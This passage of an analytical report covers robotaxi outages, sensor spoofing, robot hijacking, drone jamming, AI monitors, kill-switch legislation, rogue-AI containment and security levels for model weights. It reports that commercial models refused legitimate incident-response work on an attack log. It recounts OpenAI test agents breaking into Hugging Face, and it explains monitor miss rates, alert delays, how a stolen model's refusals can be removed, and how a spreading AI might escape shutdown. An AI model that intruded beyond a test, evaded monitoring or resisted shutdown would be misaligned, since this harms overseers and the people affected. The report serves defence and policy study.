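An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they handle 20 a minute. If requests arrive at 15 a minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut doubles that to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting. A new request then takes 10 minutes to reach a person. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that the rest send no more than 20 requests a minute.

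SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis in its summary of a hearing on the outage held the following March. That may be a count of stops rather than separate cars, since press reports put the fleet in the hundreds. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

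Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. At the hearing it apologised, but declined to say how many remote staff it has per car. Without that number, the city can't work out how large an emergency the service could handle.

It is also unclear how many cars were waiting for a response from staff and how many had no connection to request one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals, whereas Waymo attributed the problem to the backlog of requests. The two problems need different remedies, because more staff would shorten the backlog but wouldn't help a car with no signal.

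### The Wuhan stoppage

In the second case, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads across Wuhan. The stoppages began at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of cars at 100 or more, which would be up to about a tenth of Baidu's fleet in the city.

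Some passengers climbed out among moving traffic. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese column from a hundred days later, says that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road and couldn't get effective help through either the emergency button or the phone on the car's screen. It also says that several cars were hit from behind. Police reported no injuries.

According to the same column, the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered the minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. This fits a passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The car's screen displayed a message promising help in five minutes. After ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. A lost connection is therefore the most likely explanation, but the police mentioned only a suspected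 system failure, and Baidu had not published a cause by early September.

If the cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost contact with a remote computer, that case is more worrying than the one in San Francisco, where the city's infrastructure had failed and human drivers were struggling too. In Wuhan the roads and traffic lights were presumably working and the cars could still drive, yet they stood still in fast traffic. They would have avoided most of the danger by pulling over before they stopped.

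Baidu suspended the service the day after the failure. China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*) and resumed in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August, after four months off the city's roads.

### What an outage shows about an attack

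Neither stoppage was an attack, as far as anyone has reported. A fire led to the first, and the police attributed the second to a system failure. The stoppages therefore aren't evidence that anyone can break into a robotaxi company, or of how hard it would be.

These incidents show that an attacker might be able to stall a fleet without hacking a single car, either by cutting the fleet off from its servers or by flooding the remote staff with requests. The San Francisco cars held up fire engines by accident, but someone planning arson or a bombing could stall the fleet on purpose just beforehand. Axios raises a similar concern about earthquakes, floods and fires, when hundreds of stalled cars might be in the way.

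A company that knows its network is down can at least tell its customers and the police. After an attack, it might also have to keep the cars parked until it is sure the intruder can no longer send them commands.

### False positions

A car can detect that it has lost its connection and respond. Spoofing, or feeding a sensor false signals, is harder to deal with because the car keeps driving as though nothing were wrong.

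The clearest measurement on real vehicles comes from *SLAMSpoof* (2025). The researchers fired lasers at a vehicle's lidar to overwrite some of its distance readings, so that the shapes it detected no longer matched the map properly. A few false readings make little difference on a street with many distinctive corners and poles, but they can shift the vehicle's estimated position a long way where there is little to match. The researchers scored locations by this weakness and attacked from the most vulnerable ones. All three of the popular positioning methods they tested gave errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane.

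A four-metre position error could put a car in oncoming traffic, or make it miss a traffic light because its map places the light somewhere else. It would also make the minimal-risk condition unsafe, because a car that pulls over may stop in a live lane instead of on the hard shoulder.

A wrong position does not necessarily cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces each one through the car's software to its physical result. This kind of lidar attack makes the car drift out of position if lidar dominates when the software combines sensor data. A car that gives more weight to its cameras, satellite receiver or wheel rotation might detect the conflict. Another attack hides an object from the lidar and can cause a collision, but the survey's conditions for that include sustained interference at close range. Both attacks also require equipment near the road, so they are better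 suited to targeting a particular victim than to stopping a whole fleet.

If the car cross-checks its sensors and stops whenever they disagree, an attacker can strand it by causing a disagreement, even without being able to steer it off the road.

### Robots that can infect one another

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. Every robot used the same built-in keys, which had become public, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control.

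The researchers said an infected robot could search for others nearby and take them over with no human involved. The demonstration they published only reboots a robot. They first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

Later demonstrations came closer to showing an attack spread from robot to robot. At a security event in Shanghai, a compromised robot infected a second one that was not connected to any network, according to a report summarised by OODA Loop. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid. Paganini (2026) reported in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that one hacked G1 could attack others within Bluetooth range, though Laflamme had tested this on only two robots in one room.

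Two robots are too few to show much about an outbreak. The reproduction number in the formula for spread between software agents depends on how many others each agent reaches. For robots, this is the number within a few metres. A robot dog patrolling alone reaches none. In a warehouse with 30 robots in range of one another, each reaches 29, so a 5% chance of infecting each of them gives a reproduction number of about 1.45. Robots can also walk, so they could carry an infection to a building the attacker never went near.

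Unitree handled the 2026 report better. It fixed the cloud service part of the problem within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. Flaws in the robots themselves take longer to fix. In *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that closed them. According to heise online's *39C3*, Unitree said that only the next generation of hardware would solve a separate weakness in the G1's radio remote control, so owners of existing robots can't fix it with an update.

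Disconnecting a robot from the internet doesn't protect it from infected robots nearby. The roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised owners in 2025 to use only isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth. This removes some convenient features, but the protection is probably more important for a robot that has to be near people.

A hijacked robot is more dangerous than one that has only lost its connection, and the danger grows with how well the robot works. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration for a reporter in which a security expert took over a Unitree humanoid within about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its own controller, then rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. Laflamme says an attacker could also switch off collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 40 kilograms.

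### Jamming and the drones in Ukraine

Military drones face deliberate disruption every day. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, and the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's commands. Distance favours the defender. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so for transmitters of equal power

$$\frac{\text{jammer's signal}}{\text{pilot's signal}} = \left(\frac{\text{distance to pilot}}{\text{distance to jammer}}\right)^2$$

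If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from a jammer next to its target, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the pilot's. At 500 metres from the jammer, it is 400 times as strong. Pilots therefore tend to lose control in the last few seconds, when they need it most.

In *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 report for RUSI, Watling and Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. One response was to change frequencies or use stronger transmitters. Another was to let the drone steer itself on the final approach. The pilot locks on to a target in the video, and the drone's computer then tracks it and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

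Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The estimate comes from the field, not a controlled test. If it is accurate, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten, which gives it a strong reason to adopt the technology whatever it thinks about human control.

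Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in the 1 June 2025 attack on Russian air bases lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. Nobody could call those drones back after they lost the signal. People had chosen the targets beforehand, however, so the drones were still far from deciding for themselves whom to attack.

Fibre-optic drones solve the same problem while keeping a human pilot in control. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and commands, so radio jamming cannot block them. Russian forces used these drones widely in the Kursk region from 2024, and Ukraine adopted them too. The pilot has a clear picture until impact and can still break off the attack. But the drone has to carry a heavy spool, it can fly only as far as the cable reaches, often 10 to 20 kilometres, and the cable can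 snag or break.

How much control people keep over a drone depends on more than jamming. A control cable works well over a few kilometres of open ground but is useless for a long-range drone or a swarm whose cables would tangle. When cables won't work, an army facing heavy jamming has to choose between letting its drones make more decisions themselves and accepting fewer successful attacks.

### Does disruption lead to less human control?

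The robotaxi cases offer some support for the idea that it does. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively" and ask people for help less often. China's first mandatory standard for self-driving cars moves in the same direction. Ian (2026) reports in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* that under the June draft, a Level 4 car, which needs no human driver within its set conditions, may not rely on remote assistance to do the driving. China has since approved the standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

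Both changes had other reasons besides disruption. Waymo had set up its confirmation checks when its fleet was small and said it was adapting them to its current size. Remote staff cost money, so Waymo would probably have wanted fewer confirmation requests anyway. China's ministry had published draft rules in February, several weeks before the Wuhan stoppage.

Other responses relied more on people. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes rules that Shanghai brought into force on 30 October for driverless cars in testing and demonstration. Each car must have its own remote safety officer by default, but with approval one officer can cover three cars. If a car gets stuck, the company must send somebody within 15 minutes. Chongqing's new law expressly covers remote takeover by a safety officer. Waymo gave its emergency hotline staff more training.

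These rules are compatible with the national standard because a machine can need less human help and still be under human authority. A car that can reach the side of the road without advice needs less help, but its operator can still order it to stop whenever the link works. That seems a clear improvement on a car that freezes in a fast lane. A drone that continues an attack after losing contact also needs no help, but its pilot can no longer cancel the attack.

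Designers have an important choice to make about what a machine does when nobody can reach it. A driverless taxi can park itself. A weapon could return or land harmlessly, as some drones do, but then an enemy could defeat every attack by jamming the connection. The pressure to let machines carry on without people is therefore much stronger in war than on the roads, where a company can suspend its service for a few months and lose only money.

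## Attacks on safeguards and the use of emergency shutdown

An attacker can leave a model in a data centre unsupervised, even while its network works, by disabling the software that monitors it or by preventing warnings from reaching anyone. They can also deliberately trigger a working safeguard so that the AI stops unnecessarily.

### When a safeguard breaks or someone sets it off

Each request passes through a filter. If the filter fails, the request either goes through unscreened, which is the default on Microsoft's service, or is blocked. A monitor usually runs alongside the AI, so if it crashes, the AI keeps working and staff receive no alerts, just as when nothing is wrong. An alarm passes the monitor's findings to a person. It can fail even when the monitor is working, because the paging service is down or the only engineer on call is asleep.

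Engineers have long detected silent failures by having the monitor send a short signal every minute or so to confirm that it is running, while a separate system raises an alarm if the signals stop. Staff then know that the monitor is down, but until they repair it, the AI must either keep running unwatched (fail open) or stop (fail closed), which lets anyone who can break the monitor halt the AI.

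Setting off a working safeguard, including one operated by a government, can take even less access, because the attacker only has to make something look dangerous. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after receiving reports of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, that affected Fable's limits on hacking tasks. The article doesn't suggest that the reports were malicious. But if a reported jailbreak can take a model off the market, a rival company or a foreign state has a reason to look for one.

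### The Hugging Face intrusion from the defenders' side

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability, although the defenders did not know this when they began to investigate. The agents got in through the system that processes user-uploaded datasets, where a malicious dataset ran code on one machine. From there they collected login keys and moved into several internal clusters.

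Hugging Face first reported internal datasets and credentials, and its later timeline added five customer datasets, according to Philipp Dubach's review of the timeline on his website. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the intruder also gained administrator control over parts of the internal systems, including the ability to change private source code.

Hugging Face found no sign of tampering in its public models, datasets or user-hosted applications, and it checked the software it publishes and found it clean. SecureWorld cautioned in *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that the finding about public material rested on the company's own investigation. An outside check would be worth having because the intruder could have changed the source code.

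Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security logs. The connection between several signals revealed the intruder. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says none of the early probes had looked serious enough to escalate. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed, and he advises readers to discount his enthusiasm for it for that reason.

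The company cut off the intruder's access on 13 July. It then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events (17,613 by Dubach's sum of the daily totals). At one minute per event, a person would need about 290 hours. The responders gave the log to leading commercial models instead, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

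The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the days such work usually takes. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

The evidence was still hard to interpret. The agents had left long monologues, along with test code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Human intruders rarely leave so much misleading evidence by accident. Lee says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell which code was harmless.

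### Should defenders get models with fewer restrictions?

The refusals quickly led to a political argument. Forlini quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. It added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

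Hugging Face has the stronger argument, because its difficulty came from safeguards that could not identify the user. Removing them for everyone would have helped the responders, but it would also help the next intruder. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that attackers ignore guardrails anyway and that defenders need the same capabilities. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. His claim about attackers is also only partly true, since an attacker who has to use a weaker model is at a disadvantage.

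Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions, though these programmes often cover only some of the companies' models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion. There seems to be no quick way for a company that hasn't enrolled to prove its identity during an attack.

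Verified access gives attackers a new target, because anyone who steals a defender's login also gets the less restricted model. A company under attack may already have lost its logins, as Hugging Face had. Providers could require a physical security key, or a call to a named person, before they lift restrictions. The check would take a few minutes, which is acceptable when the alternative is reading 17,000 events by hand.

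An open-weight model run on the defender's own machines avoids this problem, but attackers can run it too. Defenders may also lose this option for political reasons. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, which could have left Hugging Face without its fallback.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

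OpenAI changed its alarms after the intrusion. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also announced a temporary pause in some training, describes a monitor with several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

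The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI previously focused on internal use of its leading models and on its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run that involved tools.

The rule fails closed after a delay, so work stops if an alert still has not been disproved. This is sensible for a training run that can wait, but it also means that a false alert can stop work if it is hard to disprove.

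For example, if twelve false alerts arrive in a day and each takes the full 30 minutes to clear, checking them could take up to six hours, a quarter of the day. Under the rule as OpenAI describes it, responders spend that time checking while the activity continues. If the company paused the activity before checking, the training run would stop for up to six hours.

A monitor that examines 120,000 pieces of activity a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 will produce twelve false alerts a day, even without an attacker. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for false alerts, so the real number for OpenAI's monitor could be far lower or higher.

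Alerts that arrive together do more damage than alerts spread over the day. Suppose one team needs 20 minutes to clear an alert, and a run pauses if its alert isn't cleared within 30 minutes. If three alerts arrive at once about three different runs, the team clears the first in time but would not clear the second until minute 40 or the third until minute 60. The other two runs therefore pause at minute 30, even though nothing is wrong with them.

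A company that gets many false alerts will be tempted to make its monitor less sensitive, which makes it miss more real attacks, and monitors already miss many. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of a monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor reliably caught only eight attacks, caught twelve some of the time, and never caught the other twenty. A more sensitive setting might catch the twelve more often, but it would probably also send people more alerts about harmless work. The test comes from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, so current monitors may do better.

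Thirty minutes may also be too long. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor's first finding, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide, so an agent could keep acting for about an hour. The campaign that reached Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days and averaged about 160 recorded actions an hour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, in which case an hour would have been quick enough, but a faster intruder would leave less time to respond.

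In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it is building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Its eventual goal, as quoted by Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown works even if the engineer on call is asleep, but it also means that a false alert at night stops the work before anyone has assessed it. This suits evaluations well, because they can be run again in the morning. It would be much riskier for a model that a hospital is using to order supplies.

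### What a kill switch has to switch off

A large AI system has no single off switch. Axios points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many machines. Shutting one down therefore requires a set of controls over servers, user accounts and login keys, and anything those controls don't cover can stay active.

Some of these controls are already on sale. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, offers a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it, a claim buyers would want an outsider to test.

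Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. The bill would require some companies to be able to stop an AI system answering requests, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. It would apply to companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

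The bill also describes less drastic measures for the Department of Homeland Security to consider when it writes the rules. A company might slow the system down, disable one of its abilities, or move the people who rely on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to consider the risk that such a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill allows a shutdown only after an incident has occurred. An AI interfering with a shutdown order or hiding an action from its monitor would count as an incident, so the government would not always have to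 wait for casualties. Unintended conduct would also count once it had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the order would stand, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

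Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January. Otherwise it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face intrusion in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The intrusion can't have been the original reason for the bill, because the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It is also a poor example of what the bill covers. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, whereas the intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased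 model.

### An off switch that other people can use

Nvidia made the best-known objection to remote off switches in August 2025, during a dispute about chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a built-in way to disable its processors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips run medical scanners and air traffic radar as well as AI models, so a single stolen secret could let an attacker disable that equipment too.

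Nvidia compared the idea with the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access made people distrust it.

Nvidia sells the chips that such controls would restrict, so it has a commercial reason to oppose them. It may also have been arguing against a requirement nobody had proposed. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* linked the post to the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the bill and replies in *The Chip Security Act* that it forbids kill switches and only requires companies to verify where their chips are.

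According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that AI chips should need a valid licence to operate. An uncontrolled AI would then lose its computing power when its chips' licences ran out. But an attacker who disabled the service that renews licences could stop everyone else's chips too.

A failure of the renewal service does more harm when licences are short. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days, expiry dates are spread evenly, and each chip renews only on its last day. A three-day failure then stops about a tenth of the chips. With daily licences, the same failure stops them all within a day. But a 30-day licence lets a misused chip keep running for up to 30 days. Renewing each licence a week early would protect honest users from a three-day failure, though it wouldn't stop a misused chip any sooner.

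Nvidia's objection is weaker against the AI Kill Switch Act. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and so can an intruder who controls those servers. Requiring the company to keep that ability adds less danger than putting a permanent switch in every chip. The objection does apply to the shutdown orders. The bill doesn't specify how a company should check that an order is genuine, or how it should protect the switch from intruders. A company facing a fine of $20 million a day might well obey a convincing forgery before checking it.

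One protection is to require more than one person to agree. In the invented example below, each keyholder has a 5% chance of having their key stolen and a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. All of these chances are independent.

| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance that a thief can stop the AI | Chance that the owner can't |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two keyholders | 0.25% | 9.75% |
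| Either of two keyholders | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three keyholders | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring two people out of three improves both figures. The advantage shrinks if all three keep their keys on the same company network, because one intruder could then steal all three. Companies also have to decide in advance who may use the keys. Lee's post-mortem recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that somebody already have the authority to shut it down.

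A genuine shutdown order can still do harm. TechRepublic raised the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government orders offline. For the first hospital, with its supply agent and no manual fallback, a lawful shutdown would have the same effect as the three-day attack. The bill's backup measures would help if the department made them compulsory, but the bill only requires the department to consider them.

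### Stopping an AI that has already spread

These switches work only while somebody controls the computers that run the AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do if an uncontrolled AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He looked only at technical measures with worldwide reach that the country might take alone at short notice.

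The most violent option for an emergency shutdown is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the pulse might not disable the AI's hardware. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer suggests that the materials used for large computing facilities may protect them particularly well. The power grid would probably suffer more than the AI's chips, and people would need that grid to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

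The internet has no central switch that could shut it down in an emergency. The United States could try to make the large backbone operators withdraw the routing information that directs traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.

Vermeer considers the domain name system an easier target. This directory turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. Software can also connect directly to a numerical address, so an AI needs the names far less than people do.

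Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough but much harder. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Private lines and satellites would carry some of the rest.

Payments, emergency services and power plant controls all rely on the internet, so shutting it down would do immense damage whether or not it stopped the AI. At best, a shutdown would keep the AI from spreading further. People would then have to find and delete every copy without the internet to coordinate the work.

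Vermeer's remaining option is to send other software after the AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another would hunt down copies of the AI and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, though they remain speculative. The hunters would have whole data centres to run on, while the AI might struggle to find computing power. But a hunter capable enough to defeat the AI might be just as hard to control. Vermeer suggests building an off switch into the vermin, but warns that the AI might find and use it. Nvidia raised the same objection in a much less dangerous setting.

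He concludes that none of these measures is reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with one another beforehand. If they know which machines the AI is using, they could cut the power to a data centre or a region, which would do far less damage than any of the global measures. Early detection is therefore very valuable, because these local options disappear as the AI spreads.

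Governments would also have to establish who or what was behind an attack. This emerged as a key need in crisis exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Hugging Face had the complete log of a much smaller attack but still could not name the model responsible when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI publicly identified its models five days later.

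## Security standards and legal duties for AI infrastructure

A developer can't switch off a stolen copy of a model. The most detailed security guidance for AI developers focuses on preventing such theft. It does much less to keep AI systems running, and parts of it could make an outage longer.

### What a thief gets

A developer may not notice that someone has copied a model's weights, and can't delete the copy from the thief's machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief would need only chips and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

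When a thief copies a model's weights, the developer's filters and monitors stay behind on the developer's servers. The copied model still refuses dangerous requests, but the thief can remove this behavior with further training. The thief can also search the copy for jailbreaks or prompt injections without the developer seeing any failed attempts, then try the successful ones on the developer's service.

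### Five levels of attacker

With the help of about 30 experts, RAND listed 38 methods of stealing model weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords, exploiting outdated software, or finding a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others involve espionage or force, such as reading a chip's electrical emissions, blackmailing an employee, planting a job candidate, or carrying out an armed break-in. The experts scored how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method, and judged eight methods infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

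RAND then defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Each level adds to the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password | not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers | not specified |
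| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks | 8 |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A claim to have reached SL5 would therefore be much harder to judge than a claim to have reached SL2.

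RAND considered only the theft of weights, and its SL5 measures put security well ahead of availability. For example, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault. RAND also rules out any back-up way of recovering encryption keys. That removes one way for thieves to get the keys, but an attacker who destroyed them would presumably leave the owner with files nobody could read.

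### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into a draft standard. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its 43 controls, grouped into 10 families, add to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls. The task force updated the draft on 4 June 2026 but left it at version 0.1. The next version is in progress, according to the team's page at MATS, a research training programme (*Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*).

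This first version covers only what takes years to prepare. The buildings must follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against radio signals and no windows unless safety codes require them. Chipmakers must design the required protections into the chips before manufacturing starts. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends partly on the host computer's processor, but the standard requires the AI chip to block access even if an intruder controls the host. Companies must also recruit and vet enough staff for the most sensitive jobs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a capable state, and say government may have to help.

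The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to operate at SL5 now. The main intended user is a company close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, such automation is likely to arrive before SL5 does without a change of course.

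Six months is also a long time to leave a model without the protection it needs. If tests in March show that a new model can do most of a company's research, full protection might not be in place until September. Nevo suggests in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that small prototype facilities could house such a model in an emergency. He also wants the government to own the full-scale sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. They would take years to build, and a rival might be tempted to attack before they were ready.

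### A researcher's day under SL5

The SL5 standard sets two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the whole network, which can link several sites over encrypted lines but has no connection to outside networks. The inner one surrounds each "weight enclave", an area within a single building that holds the most sensitive models.

One SL5 control allows only tested and cryptographically signed code to run in an enclave, and bans interactive coding there. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often type a line of code, look at the result and decide what to type next. Under this control, they would have to write the whole experiment in advance and submit it for testing and signing. They could still prototype quickly elsewhere on the SL5 network, but without direct access to the protected weights.

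Another control requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the secure areas, which include every office with access to the network. Anyone without the highest of five clearances needs a continuous escort who logs what they do. A separate control requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. In the original text of that control, NIST warns organisations to consider cases where safety requires an immediate response, and an emergency shutdown is an obvious example.

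The secure areas also exclude wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls. A researcher would have to leave their phone outside and couldn't look at a graph with a colleague elsewhere over video. Some rules also apply outside work. Staff at the third clearance level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth face restrictions after they leave the job.

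The control most specific to AI limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The time needed to send out the weights is

$$t = \frac{S}{B}$$

where S is their size and B is the outgoing limit. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second. Sending them all would take about 231 days, even if nobody noticed. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, at some cost in quality, would need about 58 days.

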